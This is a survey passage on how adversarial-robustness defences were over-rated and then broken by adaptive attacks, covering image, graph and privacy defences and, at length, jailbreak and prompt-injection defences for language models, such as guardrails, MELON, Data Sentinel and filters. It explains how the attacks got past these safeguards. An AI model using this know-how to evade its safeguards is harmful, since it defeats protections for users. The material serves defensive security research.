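To compute a gradient, software runs the model forwards and then works backwards, multiplying the slopes of all the steps, so a single zero slope makes the product zero. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to fix this. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but uses the slope of a smooth substitute in the backward pass.

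Write the defended model's loss as L(g(x)), where g is the step without a useful gradient, and choose a smooth function h that behaves roughly like g. For a single number x, BPDA uses

dL/dx ≈ L′(g(x)) · h′(x)

If g changes its input only slightly, the simplest choice is h(x) = x, whose slope is 1.

For example, a defence might round its input x to the nearest 0.1, giving g(x), and predict class 1 if g(x) is above 0.5. Here x is 0.62, the correct class is 1, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.2. The loss is 1 − g(x), which rises as the rounded value falls.

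- With the true slope of rounding, dL/dx = −1 × 0 = 0. The attack stays at 0.62 however many steps it takes.
- With the slope of h(x) = x, dL/dx ≈ −1 × 1 = −1. The loss rises as x falls, so steps of 0.05 take x to 0.57, 0.52, 0.47 and finally 0.42, the edge of the permitted range. This rounds to 0.4, and the class flips.

The class flips as soon as x drops below 0.55, because x then rounds to 0.5, which is not above the threshold of 0.5. The defence stops the standard attack but makes this input easier to break, since a change of just over 0.07 is enough, compared with 0.12 without the rounding.

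A random starting point in the permitted range would land below 0.55 about a third of the time, so restarts alone would soon break this toy defence. They help much less with a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values instead of one.

Athalye and colleagues used h(x) = x against defences that reduce the number of colour levels or apply JPEG compression. Other defences, such as thermometer encoding, need a purpose-built substitute. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones followed by zeros. The attack its authors designed for it left accuracy at 50%. BPDA with a smoothed version of the encoding reduced accuracy to 0% at the same cap.

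BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. It is easy to program once someone has chosen the substitute. *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes a public attack library that includes a ready-made tool for BPDA.

### Averaging over randomness

A defence may also make random choices, for example by resizing the image by a random amount. A step that raises the loss for one choice may lower it for the next. The standard repair, expectation over transformation (EOT), follows the average gradient. If t is a random transformation and t₁, …, tₙ are independent samples of it, the attack uses

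∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y)

where E is the average over the defence's random choices and y is the correct label. Each step then takes n gradient computations instead of one.

An attack can be weak because it averages over a defence's randomness at the wrong stage. Mixup Inference is a defence that blends each image with other, randomly chosen images. The original evaluation averaged the adversarial examples from several separate attacks, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. Averaging the results of failed attacks seldom produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over several blends at every step of the attack. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

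Another defence resizes each image at random and adds a random border. Its authors attacked only a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and 32.8% accuracy remained. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". The sizes and positions they describe can combine in about 12,500 ways, but expectation over transformation (EOT) only needs a fresh random sample of these at each step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%.

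### Borrowed attacks and small budgets

An attack that broke one defence can be a poor test of the next, even if its authors called it adaptive. ME-Net drops random pixels from an image and reconstructs them. The ME-Net paper used BPDA, an attack that had worked against similar defences, but did not average the gradient over the random choice of pixels. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, this attack left one version of the defence with 35% accuracy. Averaging 40 gradients at each step lowered the accuracy to 15%. This fix was already well known, but it made each step take 40 times as much computation.

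Averaging can't fix an attack with the wrong goal, either. A defence called The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and looks for suspicious changes in the scores. Its authors attacked it using EOT, which averages over the noise, with the usual loss. That loss tends to produce adversarial examples with abnormally high confidence, which the defence detected. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores of each adversarial example match those of an ordinary image from another class. After they added averaging, the defence detected none of their adversarial examples.

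Athalye and colleagues, too, reject artificial limits on computation, such as allowing the attacker fewer than several thousand steps.

Limits on computation also restrict outsiders, who have no stake in the defence. Tramèr and colleagues skipped further attacks on Mixup Inference because of the computation involved. They also skipped one version of ME-Net because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. A small computing budget is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest unless the missing test would have needed little computation.

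### k-Winners-Take-All

Most gradient masking is at least partly accidental, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, usually setting the negative ones to zero after each layer. Their defence, k-WTA, instead keeps the k largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version they found most robust, k is 10% of the numbers in the layer.

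Suppose a layer produces 3.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 1.9, and k is 2, so the next layer receives 3.1, 0, 2.0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the last number to 2.1, the next layer receives 3.1, 0, 0 and 2.1 instead. The effect can spread through every later layer. The output therefore jumps as the image changes, and the gradient at any point describes only the small region before the next jump.

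Xiao and colleagues ran four white-box attacks, including projected gradient descent, and a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a separate network and tries them on the defended one. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results and those from Tramèr and colleagues' re-evaluation, with perturbations capped at about 8/255. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made during training.

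| k-WTA network | Unaltered images | Authors' lowest result under attack | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed figure for adversarial training as 50.0%.)

Xiao and colleagues addressed the earlier work on gradient masking. They argued that BPDA would fail because the attacker would need a substitute in every layer, and the errors would accumulate. They also found that black-box attacks did no better than gradient attacks, but they tried only transfer attacks, which *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes as weak and not adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks could hardly have refuted claims of 13% and 50%. A black-box attack that queries the defended model itself would have been a better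 test.

Tramèr and colleagues first increased the number of steps from 40 to 400, but the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the scores near an image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the largest change plotted was 0.1%. They concluded that the attack needed the general slope of the wider area, so at each of 100 steps they estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random changes to the image.

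The idea is close to EOT, except that the attacker adds the randomness. It takes a lot of computation, because trying 20,000 changes at each of 100 steps requires two million evaluations for one image. The original attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps, but running them longer would not have been enough.

The k-WTA defence also undid the benefit of adversarial training. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, the same network without k-WTA kept 43.6% accuracy after adversarial training. With k-WTA, the attack used in training probably failed to find the worst examples, so the network didn't learn to resist them.

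The original evaluation looks more like misplaced confidence than neglect, since Xiao and colleagues gave reasons why BPDA, the known repair, would fail. Those reasons may even be right, because Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence another way and left open whether a smooth substitute exists. However, Xiao and colleagues also did not repeat their attacks, though doing so would have been easy.

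### Recurring themes in thirteen attacks

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, lowered the claimed robustness of each, and grouped the lessons into six themes. The last column counts the defences that they say illustrate each theme.

| Theme | What the attacker does | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defence | Includes every component, or a close approximation of it | 7 |
| Target the important parts | Finds the one or two components on which a complex defence depends | 6 |
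| Simplify the objective | Tries, for example, each wrong label in turn | 6 |
| Make the loss consistent | Ensures that a higher loss means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Vary the optimisation | Changes the method, the number of steps and the number of restarts | 5 |
| Train against a strong attack | Checks that adversarial training used an attack that works on this defence | 3 |

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" gives as its main rule that attacks should be kept simple. One defence paper had added terms to its attack's loss until the attack was trying to optimise four goals at once. Simple attacks are easier to debug, and for all thirteen defences examined, the attack that worked was simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original paper.

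The themes are not strict rules. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used an inconsistent loss in their first attack on EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks. That attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they stopped there.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. This view is supported by its finding that no theme applies to more than seven of the thirteen defences. It also reports that the attacks needed no new technical tools. The teams that proposed the defences therefore had the tools available, but choosing the right one took judgement, which a team could lack without wanting its attack to fail. The clearest exceptions to this need for judgement are cases like Ensemble Diversity, where running the existing attack for longer removed most of the claimed robustness.

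### Why strong attacks on language models cost more

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text consists of tokens, which an attacker can only swap whole, so the gradient gives just a rough hint about which swap will help. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large, unpredictable ways. They regard current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable.

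One example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that each step uses the gradient to list promising single-token swaps in the string that GCG adds to the request. GCG then runs the model on a batch of these candidates, which is the only way to find their true loss, and keeps the best one.

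This is why a default run needs 256,000 queries, whereas a 100-step image attack needs 100 gradient computations. Even so, for a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, GCG tries only 512 of the roughly 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step, or less than 0.1%. One default run for each of 100 requests takes 25.6 million queries, and ten restarts take 256 million.

Some methods reduce the computation an attack needs. Zou and colleagues also searched for one string that works on many requests, using 25 at a time, which spreads the computation across them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, but the attack still has to run the model on every candidate.

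The more computation an attack needs, the more tempting it is to stop early. A single GCG run at default settings already takes a lot, and the author can point out that others use the same settings. Another run would take just as much and might well fail even if the defence is weak. Testing against a static list of old jailbreak prompts takes less computation, but it is an even weaker test.

Scoring can also hide successful attacks. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained no phrases from a list typical of refusals. The list included "illegal" and "unethical", so a reply that gave full instructions but called them illegal would have counted as a failed attack.

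### When the evaluation gives the defence too much

Robustness can also look too high when nothing is wrong with the attack. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, separate programs that screen what reaches a model, using models that accept both text and images. Many of the attacks disguised a forbidden request, for instance as code for the model to complete. Some evaluations give the guardrail the original request, but in real use it receives only the disguised version.

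Zhang and colleagues tested a text guardrail with and without access to the original requests behind disguised prompts, using 100 prompts in each condition. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 prompts without the originals and 98 with them. Access to the originals also cut attack success from between 25% and 48% to 1%. Another defence describes the image in words and re-checks the answer. Its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3, which was not statistically significant, when the evaluation withheld the original request.

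They also counted how many refusals came from the guardrail and how many from the model behind it. The guardrail accounted for 99% of refusals when it read the original text, 41–45% when it read the disguised text, and 0% when the attacker put the request in an image, which the guardrail could not read. A results table that gave only total refusals would not show this difference.

The guardrail reads the original request however the attacker disguises it, so better disguises would not expose this error. The size of the error depends on where the defence uses the extra text. It was large for the guardrail, smaller for the defence that describes images, and absent for one that takes a majority vote among replies to reworded prompts.

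Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to software, not to careless or self-interested evaluators. The published code for the image-describing defence has a single field for the prompt, so it cannot separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. They found the same flaw in four other published testing programs and in the benchmark itself. Independent testers who reused that code would repeat the error. Storing the two texts separately and giving the defence only what the attacker sent would fix it.

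## Claimed and re-measured robustness of image, graph and privacy defences

Five studies published between 2017 and 2024 re-tested 44 defences with stronger attacks and found that nearly all gave much less protection than earlier tests had suggested. These studies are now dated, so they show how researchers tested defences at the time rather than how robust current models are. There is less work from 2025 and 2026, but it describes some of the same mistakes.

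### Ten detectors, 2017

Researchers first tried to build networks that classify adversarial examples correctly. When most of these failed, some turned to detectors, which only have to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the approach.

Carlini and Wagner considered three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know that the detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows its type but not its parameters. Six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than their authors believed even against the attacker unaware of them, simply because the attack was stronger. One detector, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81% and also rejected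 28% of ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against an attacker who knew how each one worked, and measured protection by how far the attacker had to change an image. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. For example, one team had trained its digit classifier to put adversarial examples in a separate class, which raised the average change needed from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

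The detector that held up best randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answer stays the same. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They found their loss function was badly scaled, replaced it with one that averaged over several random versions of the network, and then succeeded 98% of the time on digits. On colour photographs, the attack needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

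Another detector was picking up a quirk of the data, though it had seemed to find a basic difference between adversarial and ordinary images. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the original authors did not release their code, even when asked. Some of the new figures therefore depend on how closely the rebuilt detectors match the originals. Carlini and Wagner did discuss the defences with several of the original authors.

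### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under its own threat model and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly, mostly with BPDA and EOT, the methods for getting round useless or random gradients.

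Some of the original papers already contained signs that their attacks were too weak. The thermometer encoding team combined its defence with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but 67% under its black-box attack, which should have been the weaker of the two. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves by itself.

The paper introducing another defence, which randomly drops neurons, tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step of a longer attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. The PixelDefend paper, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, claimed 46% accuracy. It dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA made that attack possible, and accuracy fell to 9%.

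Two teams' replies appear in footnotes. One team had proposed rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, and replied that this might work better if the attacker did not know exactly how it was done. The other had proposed a way to characterise adversarial examples, and replied that it was not intended as a defence. Both replies concern what the team had claimed, not whether the new attack worked.

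### More adaptive attacks, but the same outcome, 2020

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures are rough because they come from the ten detectors and the nine ICLR papers. Researchers also became more willing to share code. Three of the ten detectors came with code in 2017, four of the nine ICLR defences had complete public code in 2018, and all thirteen teams in the 2020 study provided code at least on request.

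Attacks built from known tools still broke all thirteen defences. Many teams, like ME-Net's, had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier attack papers, including by implication some of their own. Such papers usually present only the attack that worked, so readers don't learn how the attackers found it or which attempts failed.

The one defence against attacks on speech recognition transcribes part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Its authors tried three adaptive attacks, one of them almost identical to the attack that later worked. That attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the added noise, so it had to contain an error. Tramèr and colleagues programmed the attack from its description and succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536,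 compared with 41 for an undefended system. They suspected a problem in the original attack code but could not check because its authors had not released it.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. This rules out the common objection that the attackers broke a bad copy of the defence.

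### Graph defences

A graph neural network classifies items partly by the links between them, such as citations between scientific papers. An attacker can change its answers by adding or removing links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that almost nobody proposing a defence for these networks had tested it against adaptive attacks. It reports new attacks on seven of the most popular defences, 14% of the total by its estimate. These seven defences cover the main strategies: cleaning up the graph, changing the network's design and changing its training.

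All seven graph defences were less robust than their authors had reported, and some were less robust than an undefended network. This held whether the attacker targeted single nodes or the whole graph, and whether the attacker made changes before or after training.

According to *GPromptShield* (2026), most graph defences look for some property that separates an attacker's links from genuine ones, such as a tendency to connect unlike items. They fail when an attacker who knows this chooses links without that property. Many of the 2017 detectors failed for much the same reason, and this had been published more than five years before the graph study.

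### Privacy defences and the most exposed people

Some defences protect the training data rather than the model's answers. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in that data. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, finding that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that the usual privacy measure hides the people most at risk. It is the share of training records that an attacker can identify while mistaking at most 0.1% of other records for training records. Because this share is averaged over all training records, a defence can score well while completely exposing one person. In their extreme example, a program outputs 1 if a particular person is in the data and 0 otherwise.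 That person is one of 25,000 training records, or 0.004%, so the program looks almost perfectly private. It would look even more private if more people were added to the data, but that person would still be exposed.

Ordinary models show the same effect. On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack identified 4% of the training images overall. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 trained models to calculate the rate for each image, which reached 99.9% for the most exposed one. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. The human equivalents would presumably be patients with rare conditions or incorrect records.

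Training 20,000 models to test every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues train only 64 and plant 500 artificial records, called canaries, designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real one. For an ordinary classifier, images with random wrong labels work well as canaries. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead would give 63% rather than 99.9%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

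Aerni and colleagues tested five defences with canaries and adaptive attacks and found that earlier tests had underestimated their leakage by a factor of about ten. None of the five matched a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each record and adds noise. All the models in this comparison classified at least 88% of images correctly. No DP-SGD model in the original evaluations had exceeded 80%, so the new defences had looked useful partly because they were compared with inaccurate models. The researchers who proposed the defences may have had a legitimate reason to leave out more accurate DP-SGD models. DP-SGD reaches high accuracy only with so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee becomes meaningless, and a researcher might not consider such a model a baseline.

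Aerni and colleagues changed the measure as well as the attack, so the factor of ten is not strictly an overestimation gap. On undefended models, changing the measure alone raised the result from 4% to 99.9%. Two of the five methods also had few claims to refute. One trains a new model on synthetic images, and Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier membership inference test of it. The other, a way of learning from unlabelled images, was not designed specifically to stop such attacks.

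### The figures together

The table gives selected results. The threat models differ, so the table does not rank the defences. The claimed figures for the two 2017 detectors are for simple attacks, and Carlini and Wagner reproduced them.

| Re-test | Defence | Measure | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Detector reading inner layers | Attacks detected | 99% | 81% if the attacker is unaware of it |
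| 2017 | Detector using random dropout (digits) | Attacks detected | 96% | 2% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding | Robust accuracy | 50% | 0% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Image transformations | Robust accuracy | over 60% | 0% |
| 2018 | Random resizing | Robust accuracy | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | PixelDefend | Robust accuracy | 46% | 9% |
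| 2018 | Cascade adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 16% | 15% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training | Robust accuracy | claim upheld | 47% |
| 2020 | The Odds are Odd | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| 2020 | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes | Robust accuracy | 57% | under 5% |
| 2020 | Ensemble Diversity | Robust accuracy | 48.4% | 0% |
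| 2020 | EMPIR | Robust accuracy | 13.5% (cap 0.1) | 1.5% (cap 0.031) |
| 2020 | Mixup Inference | Robust accuracy | 57% | 43.9% |
| 2020 | ME-Net | Robust accuracy | 35% | 15% |
| 2020 | ME-Net with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50% | 32% |
| 2020 | One detector per class, with a separate classifier | Robust accuracy | 30% | 11% |
| 2020 | One detector per class, without one | Robust accuracy | 55% | 37% |
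| 2023 | Seven graph defences | Accuracy under attack | as published | lower for all seven |
| 2024 | Five privacy defences | Leakage | earlier tests | about ten times as high |

The size of a drop can mislead. Mixup Inference lost only 13 percentage points, but the same model without it scores 42.5%, so the defence had almost nothing left to lose. A fairer measure is the share of the claimed benefit that survives:

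S = (R_new − R_base) / (R_claimed − R_base)

Here R_base is the robust accuracy of the same model without the defence. For Mixup Inference, S = (43.9 − 42.5) / (57 − 42.5), or about 10%. For ME-Net with ordinary training, R_base is close to zero, so S is about 15/35, or 43%. ME-Net failed only partially, and some of its benefit may be real. Tramèr and colleagues found that the network inside ME-Net kept about 10% accuracy even when they attacked it alone.

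S can also be negative. Adversarial training alone gives ME-Net's network more than 40%, and adding ME-Net lowers this to 32%. A team that reports only its claimed 50% would recommend a component that makes the model easier to attack. (All these accuracies are upper bounds, so a better attack could change S again.)

### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training is the main approach whose robustness largely survived re-measurement. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for it. They list checks for gradient masking and note that Mądry and colleagues had already run all of them. The method has no component that obstructs gradients, so the standard attack, given enough steps, is a reasonable test.

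It also achieves less than was claimed for many of the broken defences. An accuracy of 47% means the attack still succeeds on about half the images, whereas an undefended network classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly. At the time, researchers had found the method hard to scale to large image collections, and training against one kind of change gave only limited protection against others.

The second ICLR defence to survive, cascade adversarial training, had an even lower claimed robustness of 16%. Athalye and colleagues explain that its authors had used a strong attack themselves. Both papers got into a leading conference, which suggests that reviewers don't always reject defences with middling reported figures, though it doesn't show how many equally honest papers they turned away.

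Some versions of adversarial training deserve less trust than others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field combined with a testing tool, describes a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used variant, also masks gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings.

### How the defences were chosen

How the defences were selected matters, because someone who looks for weak ones will find them. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest detection papers, and Athalye and colleagues took every eligible paper from one conference, so neither could pick easy targets. "Seven of nine" is a real rate for ICLR 2018, but not for other years or conferences.

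Tramèr and colleagues used their judgement to select thirteen peer-reviewed defences that each illustrated a different idea, and they report every one they originally selected. Some looked strong beforehand. They expected one to be a strong candidate because it improved on an earlier defence, and initially believed that another, which has a detector for each class, would withstand their attacks. Because the thirteen were not a random sample, breaking them all doesn't show what percentage of such defences could be broken. With a random sample, the same result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% could be, since 0.79¹³ is about 0.05.

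Aerni and colleagues selected five varied methods to illustrate particular mistakes and left out several that others had already broken. Selection before publication is harder to judge for all of these studies, because a team that fails to break a defence may never write a paper about it. Carlini also took part in the studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020, and Tramèr in those of 2020 and 2024. Their success shows that the defences were weak, but not that an average team could have found the weaknesses.

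Most of the attacks stayed within the original threat models. The new attack on EMPIR used a cap of 0.031 rather than the original 0.1, so every change it made was also allowed under the original cap, and the result refutes the claim. The 2017 study departed further from the original tests. It tested one detector on digits and small photographs instead of the collection originally used, and it assumed an attacker who knew the detector, which some of the original tests had not considered. The six detectors that also did badly against an attacker unaware of them are therefore the clearest failures in that study.

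### Work from 2025 and 2026

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many assessments of attacks still use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. An attack that looks strong in such a comparison may be a poor choice for testing a defence.

Newer defences revive PixelDefend's idea by using diffusion models, a type of image generator, to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found that faulty gradients and tests based on a single cleaning attempt had inflated the measured robustness of these defences. Versions that clean the image several times and take a majority vote also collapsed.

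Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct training data, such as faces, from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers kept testing new defences with fixed attacks at fixed settings, even though the defences changed the gradients the attacks depend on. Some of these defences had seemed to escape a general pattern in which models gain privacy only by becoming easier to fool with adversarial examples. They fitted the pattern considerably better when tested with adapted attacks.

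### Incentives, difficulty or both

Some of the failures fit the incentive explanation because an easy, familiar check would have exposed them. Attacks with many steps were standard by 2018, yet one ICLR team used a single step. Testing on a second set of images would have exposed the digit-border mistake. Carlini and Wagner say that their recommendations may seem obvious, but that most of the papers they examined followed none of them. Still, none of this proves a motive. The thermometer encoding team published the black-box figure that undermined its own claim, so it seems more likely to have missed the warning than to have tried to hide it.

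The difficulty of attacking a defence explains other cases better. The ICLR teams could hardly have used BPDA, because Athalye and colleagues introduced it to break those teams' defences. The dropout detector withstood Carlini and Wagner's first attack even though they wanted to break it. The speech recognition team put real work into three adaptive attacks, which apparently failed because of a programming detail.

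Most of the evidence is consistent with both incentives and inexperience. A team may borrow an adaptive attack because doing so saves time and satisfies reviewers, or because it has never designed one. Newcomers to graph and privacy research may have repeated the same mistake because they had not read the work on images, but they also had little to gain from reading it.

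## Claimed and re-measured robustness of language model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that language model defences were being tested less well against adaptive attacks than image defences had been a decade earlier, even though researchers had years of broken image defences to learn from. Many teams ran only a fixed list of old jailbreak or injection prompts. Others ran a published attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence, usually with little compute. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve recent defences and got past all of them, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most.

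### The twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues chose defences that work in four different ways.

- Prompting defences change the text around the task. Spotlighting uses markers to separate the user's task from outside data, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that data. RPO adds a piece of text that an optimiser has tuned to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defences adjust the model's weights using examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections.
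- Filters are separate classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of the model. The four tested were Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and treats the data as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same actions, the data must have prompted them.

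### Four kinds of attack

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose more. Nasr and colleagues used GCG for the gradient version, but only against RPO.

Their reinforcement learning attack gives a language model the description of the defence. The model writes an attack, receives the result and a score, and tries again. It gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

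The search attack kept a pool of earlier attempts, and a language model wrote new variants of them. A second model graded each result from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would have given the search nothing to improve on. Each search could query the defended system up to 800 times, and when the target was a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score. People supplied the remaining attacks through a public contest.

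Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the effort required. Their attack on Data Sentinel shows how stopping an attack early can make a defence look robust. At first the defence stopped every attempt and the scores stayed low. Midway through training, the attacker found a few inputs that partly worked, and it then improved quickly until it had a reliable attack.

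The opposite error, making a defence look weaker than it is, also occurred. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to get high scores with a trick that was unrelated to the defence's robustness. Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited the scoring.

### Success rates before and after

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to hidden instructions meant to divert it. Nasr and colleagues selected 80 of its cases. They measured the table's static rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the four filters and MELON themselves, using AgentDojo's standard attack. The model was Gemini-2.5 Pro unless the table lists another. For the other defences, the static column gives the designers' claims where these are comparable.

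| Defence | Static attack or original claim | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| StruQ | near zero | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | almost no missed attacks | bypassed in every case |
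| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| MELON on Llama-3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Against MELON on Llama, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defence, by finding inputs that happened to work only in the real run. Once the attacking model had the paper and the code, it quickly found a way to behave differently in the two runs, which raised the rate to 95%.

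Other researchers have broken some of the same defences. Jia and colleagues adapted the GCG attack to StruQ and reached a success rate of about 100% on one benchmark, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

### What the undefended models show

The static attack succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini-2.5 Pro with no defence, so the 28% for Spotlighting was little improvement. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 0% of the time with or without a defence. A team that tested its defence on GPT-5 Mini with this attack could have reported perfect protection for a defence that did nothing, even though the search attack broke the undefended model in 75% of cases.

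The next table gives the success rate of the search attack on both models and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed with Gemini-2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 90% | 81% | 39% |
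| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard gave the most protection with Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay as robust if it were adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

Spotlighting appears useful on GPT-5 Mini, where it lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, but it made almost no difference on Gemini. Some of the benefit on GPT-5 Mini may be real, but each figure comes from a single search per case, and results vary a lot between searches. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated searches would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini too.

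### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and set 40 challenges on AgentDojo tasks. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, but nobody told them which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. Together they still beat every challenge, with successful attacks including 265 on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

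Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, defence and model. The search succeeded on 69% of them. Together, the contestants succeeded on all 29, in as few as 50 queries. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people tried each challenge, while the search ran once. It is fairer to compare the search with the three individuals who attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

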